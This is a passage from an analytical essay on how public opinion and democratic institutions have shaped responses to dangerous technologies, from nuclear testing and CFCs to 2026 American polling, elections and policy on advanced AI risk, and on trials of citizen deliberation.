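Public pressure had a better effect on nuclear testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. Scientists then organised petitions against testing, and researchers in St. Louis found rising levels of radioactive strontium in baby teeth they collected. In 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

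Public pressure was only part of the reason the United States joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Early letters to Congress were heavily against it, and Kennedy's administration helped to organise a campaign in its favour. By September, polls showed about 80% support, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Cuban missile crisis had also given both governments a strong reason to negotiate. In the Soviet Union, where no comparable public movement could form, objections to testing came from insiders such as the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

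The treaty also addressed only the danger that people could see. It greatly reduced fallout, but testing continued underground, the two countries went on building weapons, and the far greater danger of nuclear war remained. Parents had been worried about radioactive milk, and once that worry faded, so did much of the public pressure.

Public opinion also helped to protect the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the United States banned most such uses of the gases in 1978. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty initially required rich countries to halve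 their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments phased the gases out almost completely.

Governments acted before scientists had firmly established what caused the ozone hole, so a democracy can act on a warning without waiting for a disaster. But several things made the decision easier than most. People could picture skin cancer, they could switch to other products at little cost, and chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. Democracies also disagreed. The United States pushed for deep cuts in CFCs, while Britain and France, which had large producers of their own, resisted them. The Soviet Union, which faced no pressure from voters, also signed the Montreal Protocol.

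### Asteroids and the absence of public demand

The American search for asteroids succeeded with hardly any public pressure. Asteroids ranked near the bottom of the spending priorities in Friedman's survey. Congress took an interest mainly because astronomers warned it of the danger, and a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994 strengthened their case. The search had focused on kilometre-wide objects, but in 2005 Congress gave NASA the harder task of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020.

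Congress funded NASA's search for near-Earth objects despite voters' lack of interest, partly because the programme was cheap. NASA spent about $4 million on it in 2009 and $40 million in 2014, or roughly 13 cents per American in 2014. However, astronomers had found fewer than half of the 140-metre objects by the 2020 deadline, and no politician suffered politically for this. When the public is indifferent, legislators can still follow expert advice, but they have little reason to make sure the work gets done.

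### Wealth, state capacity and elections

Democracies tend to be richer than autocracies and to have more capable governments. A rich country can afford hospitals and food imports under any political system, so some of democracy's apparent advantage may come from money and competent administration. In support of this, Knutsen and Kolvani found that moving from the least to the most impartial and rule-following administration was associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people, while moving from the least to the most democratic system was associated with 20 fewer.

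But these two estimates are hard to separate. When Knutsen and Kolvani used a different measure of state capacity, democracy's estimated effect grew from 20 to about 120 fewer deaths, though it was still statistically uncertain. Trust may also matter. A Niskanen Center commentary on a large COVID-19 study confirms that countries did better where people trusted each other and their governments, but it finds that state capacity mattered more than the original study found.

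Adjusting for wealth and capacity could also hide part of democracy's effect. If elections lead governments to build better hospitals or appoint more honest officials, a study that compares only countries with equally good hospitals and officials will miss that benefit. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run. Sen thought in 1999 that democracy and growth probably had no clear relationship, so this reply depends on a disputed result.

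A stronger reply is that neither wealth nor state capacity explains the famine record. India was poor when its large famines ended, and Sen points out that Botswana and Zimbabwe got through severe droughts in the early 1980s without famine. A capable government protects people from catastrophe only if it has a reason to, and its capacity can also make a bad policy more destructive. Only a powerful state could have forced the Great Leap Forward on hundreds of millions of people, or employed tens of thousands to develop banned weapons.

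Porter and Gibbons accept that democracies outperform existing autocracies but doubt that elections are the reason. They note that many scholars credit liberal institutions, such as civil liberties and the rule of law. Martín-Martín and colleagues analyzed each part of the democracy index separately, and their data partly fit this view. For each part that had a clear effect, the table shows the change in excess deaths per million people for a typical difference between countries (one standard deviation).

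| Part of the democracy index | Change in excess deaths per million |
|---|---|
| Political culture | −655 |
| Functioning of government | −416 |
| Civil liberties | −315 |
| Electoral process and pluralism | −228 |

Elections had the smallest effect of the four. But countries that score well on one part usually score well on the others, so the analysis cannot show what would happen if a country kept its civil liberties and gave up equal voting. Sen's mechanism needs both, because rulers who cannot lose office feel less pressure from a newspaper report and have more reason to silence the newspaper. No country today is a good test of a fully liberal system without democracy.

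### Dangers that have never occurred

A clean record is very weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose democracies and autocracies have each held nuclear weapons for a total of 300 country-years since 1945, and neither has started a nuclear war. If the yearly risk were 0.1% for a democracy and 0.5% for an autocracy, the chance of a clean record would be 74% for the democracies and 22% for the autocracies, or 16% for both together. If the risks were reversed, the chance of two clean records would still be 16%, so the record cannot show which kind of government is more dangerous. The problem is worse for extinction, because anyone alive to examine the record will find that it has not happened.

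Researchers could count near misses instead, but those counts would have the same problem as official COVID-19 deaths. The US Department of Defense has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. The Soviet Union published no such list, so a simple count would make the more open country look more dangerous.

Porter and Gibbons conclude that the best available method is the indirect one of asking which systems generally make informed, rational and long-term decisions. However, the historical record mostly concerns the ability to respond to harm that has already begun. Democracies prevented famine by noticing hunger and correcting their policies, and governments learned from the first waves of COVID-19 deaths. An existential catastrophe allows no correction afterwards. The Montreal Protocol and the asteroid search are closer comparisons because governments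 acted on a forecast, but both were cheap and aroused little lasting opposition.

The studies also compare averages, which may be the wrong measure. A famine mostly harms the country whose government failed to prevent it, whereas an engineered pathogen that escapes from one laboratory could kill people everywhere. The danger to humanity from this kind of technology would depend less on the typical democracy or autocracy than on the most reckless government that has it.

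## Public opinion and government action on advanced AI

Advanced AI is a current test of the argument that voters' mistakes make democracy bad at governing dangerous technology. In American polls in the autumn of 2026, most people were worried about AI's risk to human survival, and even more wanted the government to impose safety standards, but the federal government relied mainly on voluntary commitments. If voters' mistakes were holding policy back, we would expect most people to see little danger and want few rules. Either politicians were ignoring the public, or people cared too little about the issue for politicians to fear losing votes over it.

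### The autumn 2026 polls

Three pollsters surveyed Americans about AI in September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Public First, a London company, surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

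| Pollster | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| Public First | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
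| Quinnipiac | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac | What American AI companies should do | Stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems 30%, slow down 47% |
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development in the United States | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Support for a pause depends on the alternatives a poll offers. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, nearly half chose to pause. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, and only 30% wanted to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Public First's question also combined two ideas, that AI is already good enough and that a pause would reduce the risks, so people who have no use for better AI could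 have given the same answer as people who fear extinction.

The 73% who were concerned about human survival feared different things. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who expects terrorists to design a pathogen with AI may want different rules from someone who expects developers to lose control of AI.

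Support for regulation is the clearest result. The question about safety standards mentioned a cost, and 86% still said yes. It did not mention competition with China, President Donald Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown, but that does not seem to be the public's first concern. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

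### How stable the concern is

Question wording changes the size of these majorities more than their direction. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Another 37% chose the middle answer, and some of them would presumably have picked a side if Pew had not offered that option.

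All the September polls followed alarming news about AI. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, endorsed the idea.

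Polls that began after these warnings can't show how much the warnings changed people's minds. A repeated Quinnipiac University Poll question suggests that general attitudes hardly changed. In September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. Fear of extinction may still have risen, since a person can find AI useful at work and also think it could cause a disaster.

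People also seem to believe AI leaders' warnings without trusting the leaders themselves. About half of Public First's respondents thought AI leaders were sincere when they said the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers are compatible because a warning that might hurt a company's business is more believable than a reassurance that would help it.

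The longer trend differs between political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the share of people who were concerned about this outcome:

| Group | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of AI progress and public warnings. If they had responded only to the evidence, both should have become more worried, unless conservatives had already taken most of it into account in 2023. Party cues are a likelier explanation, since Trump dismisses warnings about extinction and many conservatives trust his judgement. In August 2025, Republicans were still slightly more likely than Democrats to name AI as a probable cause of extinction. By late September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious,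 according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

The parties are closer on milder questions. AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. Among 2024 presidential voters, 60% of Trump's and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. Even among Trump's voters, slightly more wanted a pause (44%) than wanted to continue (40%).

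Individual opinions can still shift quickly when people hear something new. When the Rainey Center, a policy group, told voters that modern data centres recycle their water, net support for data centres rose by 31 percentage points. A shift that large suggests many people had not thought much about the subject. The effect would probably be smaller in a real campaign, because the group asked voters straight after giving them a favourable fact, and no opponent had a chance to respond.

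The Harvard talk mentioned earlier had a smaller effect than the jump in the median estimate suggests. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 61% of the 89 participants gave the same estimate before and after. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from 50% to 70% because participants had to choose one of seven broad ranges, and it crossed into the next one. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

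### How much AI counted in the vote

Concern about AI affects an election only if it changes votes. Four polls around the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 measured whether it did, and their results differed widely.

| Poll | Measure | AI or data centres | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News exit polls | A major factor in the vote | Over half (data centres) | Not voters' most crucial issue |
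| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Among the most important issues for the vote | 35% (AI) | Economy 85%, Iran war 64% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Extremely important to the vote | 30% (building data centres) | Iran 47% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1% (AI) | Last of all the options |

The first row comes from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and the next two come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The last comes from Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, quoted in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

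Much of the difference comes from whether an issue has to compete with others. A voter can call five issues important but usually has only one main reason for a vote. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, so only a minority named anything else. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) similarly puts the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of voters' priorities.

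If 1% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by two percentage points, which can matter in a close race. But those voters would have to agree about AI and be willing to leave their usual party, and a candidate who courted them would have to avoid losing other voters.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters. Inflation was on 93% of their lists, and AI or data centres on 6%. Cygnal's result matched the staff's expectations, but the exit polls showed that they had underestimated how many voters would take data centres into account.

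They might have done better with a question about local issues. In November, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centre measures. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

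In these votes, people complained mostly about electricity bills, water use and the environment rather than extinction. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% of people expected data centres to raise their electricity rates and only 14% would be willing to live near one. Wider unease about AI may have added to the opposition. Buchanan heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" and wonder whether they would increase surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry about losing control over a fast-changing world rather than about any one thing AI had done.

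### What governments have done

The federal government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. In early December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

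The accord covers part of what the public wants. An outside auditor can catch problems that a company's own staff overlook or hide. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and breaking a voluntary commitment is not illegal. Quinnipiac asked about *requiring* companies to meet independent standards. On a related issue, the Rainey Center found that 61% of voters wanted Congress to turn a voluntary pledge on data centres into binding law, while 15% thought the pledge was enough.

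States have gone further than Congress. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the most powerful AI models. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. That month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that differing state rules would hold the industry back. Congress had been less willing to stop the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

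| What people told pollsters in 2026 | What governments had done |
|---|---|
| 86% want companies to have to meet independent safety standards | A voluntary federal accord with outside audits, and state laws on safety plans and incident reports |
| 77% want companies to slow down or stop | No federal slowdown, with the president opposed to one |
| 72% oppose an AI data centre in their community | Restrictions in many places where voters could decide directly |

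Industry money is one possible reason for the first two gaps. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in August 2025. Its groups backed candidates from both parties. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, describes some AI leaders as inviting regulation, but not too much of it. Yet Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the well-funded groups opposed to slowing AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. Spending can also have effects that election results don't capture, for example if legislators avoid a subject for fear of attack advertisements.

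Democrats won control of Congress in November. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, running on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Data centres were probably not the main reason for these wins. Trump's approval rating was 32% to 36% in autumn polls, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterms even when he is more popular than that. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, but they still mostly voted Republican.

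Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, nevertheless became more sceptical of data centres during the campaign. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo took their shift as a sign of public pressure, though he had not seen their private polling.

### Whether policy follows average citizens

Political scientists have long argued over whether such gaps between opinion and policy are normal in the United States. The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile, recorded which major interest groups were for or against the change, and checked whether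 the government adopted it within four years.

The opinions of middle-income people, taken alone, predicted policy fairly well. Gilens and Page then put all three influences into one regression, in which larger numbers mean a stronger link with policy.

| Influence | On its own | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
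| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that the preferences of middle-income citizens had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and organised interests. They concluded that average citizens mostly get what they want when one of those groups wants it too. If this is right, voters' misperceptions about existential risk can do little damage on their own.

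Critics replied that the data cannot separate the groups so clearly. Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that the model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Peter Enns pointed out that when the opinions of two groups rise and fall together, a government that follows one also serves the other. Gilens answered that this is representation by coincidence, and that it fails when the two groups disagree.

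Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups were on the same side of about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they differed, the affluent group got its way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Chance could easily produce a split that size in a sample of 185 if both groups had equal influence. However, this count treats a narrow majority the same as a large one, so it may miss differences that the original model could detect.

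The dispute does not affect the finding that American policy changes slowly, whoever wants the change. Gilens and Page found that even when about 80% of the public favoured a new policy, the government adopted it within four years only 43% of the time. By that standard, the lack of a federal law a few months after a poll showing 86% support is normal, and would remain normal for some time.

Page had reached a more hopeful conclusion with Robert Shapiro in 1983. They found 357 large changes in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked how policy changed afterwards. When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often on issues that people cared about. Opinion may have followed policy in some of these cases, but the pattern suggests that public support for regulation has less effect when people rarely think about the issue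 than when they vote on it.

Neither study applies neatly to AI, because business leaders are divided. The public had been worried for years before the accord. In July 2023, 70% of American voters already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The accord came less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, which would fit Gilens and Page's view that governments act when powerful interests do. It also came five weeks before an election, which would fit the view that governments respond to voters. Because both pressures were present at once, it is impossible to tell from this case alone which view is right.

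### Ignored or discounted

There is a good case that politicians have ignored real public alarm about AI. Majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast, and support for safety standards stays high even when pollsters mention a cost. Many people also see nobody to vote for on this issue. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy.

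So few voters may say AI drove their vote because the parties don't offer them a choice on it. If two candidates take the same position on AI and opposite positions on taxes, even a voter who thinks AI is more important has to choose between them on taxes, and will truthfully tell a pollster that taxes decided it. Local ballot measures let people vote on a single issue, and voters used them against data centres almost everywhere they could.

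Politicians may instead be right to discount public concern about AI because it is shallow. Republicans who opposed data centres did not leave their party over them. A single fact about water changed many people's answers, and concern about extinction has come to depend partly on ideology. The local votes show that people will act on a visible problem near their homes, but not that they would act on a small probability of extinction.

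Both readings seem partly right. Concern about the local costs of AI changed how candidates in both parties campaigned. Many people also worry about extinction, but there is no clear sign yet that any politician has lost an election over it.

Voters' shallow concern does not fully explain why politicians have held back. Supporting safety standards gains politicians few votes, but it should also lose them few, since only 9% of the public opposes the standards. The resistance must therefore come largely from other sources, possibly including the industry's money, Trump's belief that China would gain an advantage, and uncertainty about which rules would work.

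To help separate the two explanations, researchers could run an experiment adapted from Gilens, Mendelberg and Short's survey about governors. It would describe two candidates who differ on AI safety standards, taxes and health care, and measure how many votes each difference changes. If the difference on AI changed many votes, the issue's low rank in the midterms would reflect a lack of choice between candidates. If it changed almost none, politicians would be right that few people vote on the issue.

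### Whether the public would over-regulate

Some opponents of regulation think the public exaggerates the danger, and that a government which followed public opinion would delay useful technology for little benefit. Public First's results give this view some support. They show that 17% of respondents think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, a far higher probability than the median forecast in any expert group described earlier. The median AI researcher in a large 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 5%.

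It is harder to show that the rest of the sample was wrong. Public First's question had no deadline and offered words instead of numbers. A person who accepts the researchers' 5% chance of extinction could reasonably call it "significant" or "moderate". In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public was *less* worried than experts about smaller AI disasters.

The case for regulation depends less on the exact probability than on what the rules would achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better medicine from AI would save a million lives a year, so that a one-year delay costs a million lives. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

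1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125 percentage points.

If the total risk is 3%, as the AI experts in the forecasting tournament estimated, a delay has to remove about 1/240 of it to be worthwhile. If the risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate, the delay has to remove about 1/30. Someone with the lower estimate could still favour a delay that made AI much safer, but even someone with the higher estimate should oppose one that achieved nothing because other countries carried on. Critics who think a slowdown would just let China take the lead therefore have a stronger argument than those who only say the public is too frightened.

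Existing law cannot adequately replace new rules against the worst outcomes. Persily noted that liability law can address some specific harms from AI but not existential risk. Lawsuits deter companies by making them pay for harm after it happens, but nobody could sue after human extinction. Penniman therefore wants a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies release them.

Voters' influence may do the most harm when they push for policies that don't address the danger. In the Rainey Center's poll, 48% of voters wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if companies then built more data centres overseas, while 28% wanted to make building in the United States easier. Putting local concerns first is reasonable for someone worried about water, but it does little to reduce the risk of extinction, because a dangerous AI system would threaten the same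 people wherever its developers trained it.

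## Trials of citizen deliberation and institutions for the long term

People usually answer a poll within seconds, and a single fact about water changed many voters' opinions of data centres. Reformers have tried to make such first impressions matter less in two ways. Some give a random sample of citizens time and information before asking for their opinion. Others create public bodies whose officials do not face the next election. Citizens who deliberate often change their minds, but governments have acted on only some of their conclusions. Governments have also closed or weakened several of the bodies meant to consider the long term.

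### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think about an issue if it had studied it. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, describe one from September 2019 called America in One Room:

1. An advisory committee with differing political views checked briefing papers on 47 policy proposals, which gave arguments for and against each one.
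2. Researchers drew a random sample of registered voters from a national panel and asked them to rate the proposals from 0 to 10.
3. The 523 participants spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas, where the organisers randomly assigned them to moderated groups of about 13.
4. Participants discussed the proposals in these groups and questioned panels of experts with opposing views.
5. Before going home, they answered the original questions again.

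A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without deliberating, so the researchers could separate the effect of the weekend's deliberation from the effect of the news. The format also counters rational ignorance, because people who have to discuss a briefing paper with a dozen others have a reason to read it.

Republicans and Democrats started out strongly polarised on 26 of the proposals, and the two parties' average positions moved closer together on 20 of these. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, for example among Republicans on the toughest immigration measures. The control group hardly changed.

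Ten months later, participants' policy views had largely moved back, and the remaining effect compared with the control group seemed to have disappeared. But their voting intentions still differed shortly before the 2020 presidential election, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the gap to increased political engagement. It may also reflect who took part, since people willing to spend a weekend discussing politics may differ from people who only fill in questionnaires. The changes over the weekend are stronger evidence, because they are measured against the same people's earlier answers.

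### A trial on climate change

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports on a similar American poll about climate and energy, held online in 2021 with 962 participants and a control group of 661. Software moderated the 104 small groups. It limited each contribution to 45 seconds, prompted quiet members to speak, and asked each group whether it was ready to move on.

Participants changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support for action rose from about 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more willing to build new nuclear power plants, and most Republicans remained wary of phasing out oil and gas by 2050, so participants did not simply adopt one party's programme. On 22 of the 27 most polarised questions, the changes differed significantly from those in the control group.

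The poll may also have affected how people voted. Just before the 2022 midterm elections, participants who considered climate change important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, while the control group showed almost no such link. Deliberation had no strong effect on party support overall. If the result is right, a weekend of discussion can connect an opinion to a vote a year later, a connection that most people's worries about AI have lacked. But the researchers asked how important climate change was after the deliberation, so participants who called it important may have differed in other ways from people in the control group who said the same.

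Participants in a deliberative poll all read the same briefing, so a misleading briefing can lead them all to the same mistake. Climate scientists agree on enough for an advisory committee to check a briefing's main facts, but on extinction from AI, a committee would have to choose between experts whose estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Organisers could test how much the choice of experts matters by splitting the participants at random into two halves and giving each half a briefing by a rival group of experts. If the halves reached opposite conclusions, the poll's results would mainly reflect which briefing people had read.

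### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and meets for longer, and its members write their own proposals. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. The organisers began with random addresses from the national statistics office.

| Stage | People |
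|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 |
| Answered a questionnaire | 734 |
| Were willing and able to attend all four days | 177 |
| Took part | 40 |

Only 2.5% of the people who received a letter volunteered. Volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a university education and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers partly corrected for this with a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political position, which gave people from under-represented groups a better chance of selection. The weighting could not remove every difference between people who spend two weekends discussing AI and other people.

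On the first day, the members learned about AI and agreed on rules for discussion. They then chose five priority issues and drafted and approved 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, long-term research funding, help for people changing careers and labels for work made by humans. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents had said they were worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the five issues was specifically about this danger, although the members' opening message asked for limits on autonomous decisions by AI.

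Forty people are also too few to settle a close question. If 55% of the public would support a proposal after deliberating, there is about a 21% chance that most of a random group of 40 would oppose it. With 523 people, as in the Dallas poll, the chance is about 1%. Assemblies can reduce this problem by adopting only proposals that win large majorities.

### Deliberation about AI

Several other groups of citizens deliberated about AI in 2025 and 2026, mostly about its everyday uses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as employment, health care and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

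A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. This kind of result helps companies design products but doesn't address whether a government should let them build more powerful systems.

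Local and state governments have also consulted residents about AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how the county should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. California instead opened an online discussion to every resident in May 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the most popular themes were holding AI companies responsible for harm, limiting AI's use of resources, and setting rules for safe use. Because participants chose to join, the results reflect the views of interested Californians, which may differ from those of the wider public.

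An assembly could also consider catastrophic risk directly. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which doesn't require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident. This role fits the evidence from the forecasting tournament, where even specialists still disagreed about the probability of extinction after months of debate. Citizens could decide what probability would be too high without having to estimate the actual one.

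In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a worldwide assembly on how fast AI companies should advance. They compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but will cooperate only if they expect the others to. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 points to each of two companies, racing ahead is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A company should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same.

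Landemore and Tang want to raise that expectation through independent inspections and a witness that all sides trust. Bringing people together across borders is feasible, since Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* mentions an earlier deliberative poll with more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries. It is less clear that governments would listen. The proposal also fails if a company or country values winning the race more than a shared slowdown, because it would then have no reason to stop even if it trusted the other side.

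### Whether governments act on the results

In 2017, South Korea's government agreed to respect the conclusion of a citizens' panel on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, which President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel. At first, 37% of the panel wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to cancel them and the rest were undecided. After about a month of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5% of the 471 members voted to finish them, and the government resumed construction. The panel also favoured reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power over time.

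In Ireland, a 100-member assembly established in 2016 led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it substantially shaped the government's climate plan. But the wider public does not always follow an assembly. In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that grew out of a later assembly's work, although the government had changed the proposed wording. People outside the assembly had not heard the discussion that persuaded its members.

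France's climate convention had a more disputed result. Its 150 randomly chosen members met over seven weekends and made 149 proposals for cutting emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of such assemblies, puts the share implemented at more than 60%. Such figures depend on whether weakened proposals count as implemented. In 2021, the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

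These cases suggest that a government is most likely to act on citizens' recommendations when it asks a narrow question and commits in advance to following the answer. The South Korean panel had to choose whether to finish two reactors, while the French convention produced a broad set of proposals from which ministers could pick. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has recommended an assembly on AI, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent one in Britain. Either assembly could produce a long list of recommendations that nobody has promised to follow.

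### Speaking for future generations

Ordinary deliberation still leaves out people not yet born. Researchers in Japan have tried to include them through "future design", in which some participants speak for later generations. They tested the idea in 2014 with students at Kochi University of Technology, who played a game in a chain of five "generations" of three people each.

Each generation had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. The first generation could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Option A reduced both amounts for the next generation by 900 yen, while option B left them unchanged. If every generation chose A, the five generations would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, or 9,000 in total. If all chose B, each would receive 2,700 yen, or 13,500 in total.

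In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups but still received a share of the present group's money.

| | No representative | One representative |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the sustainable option | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
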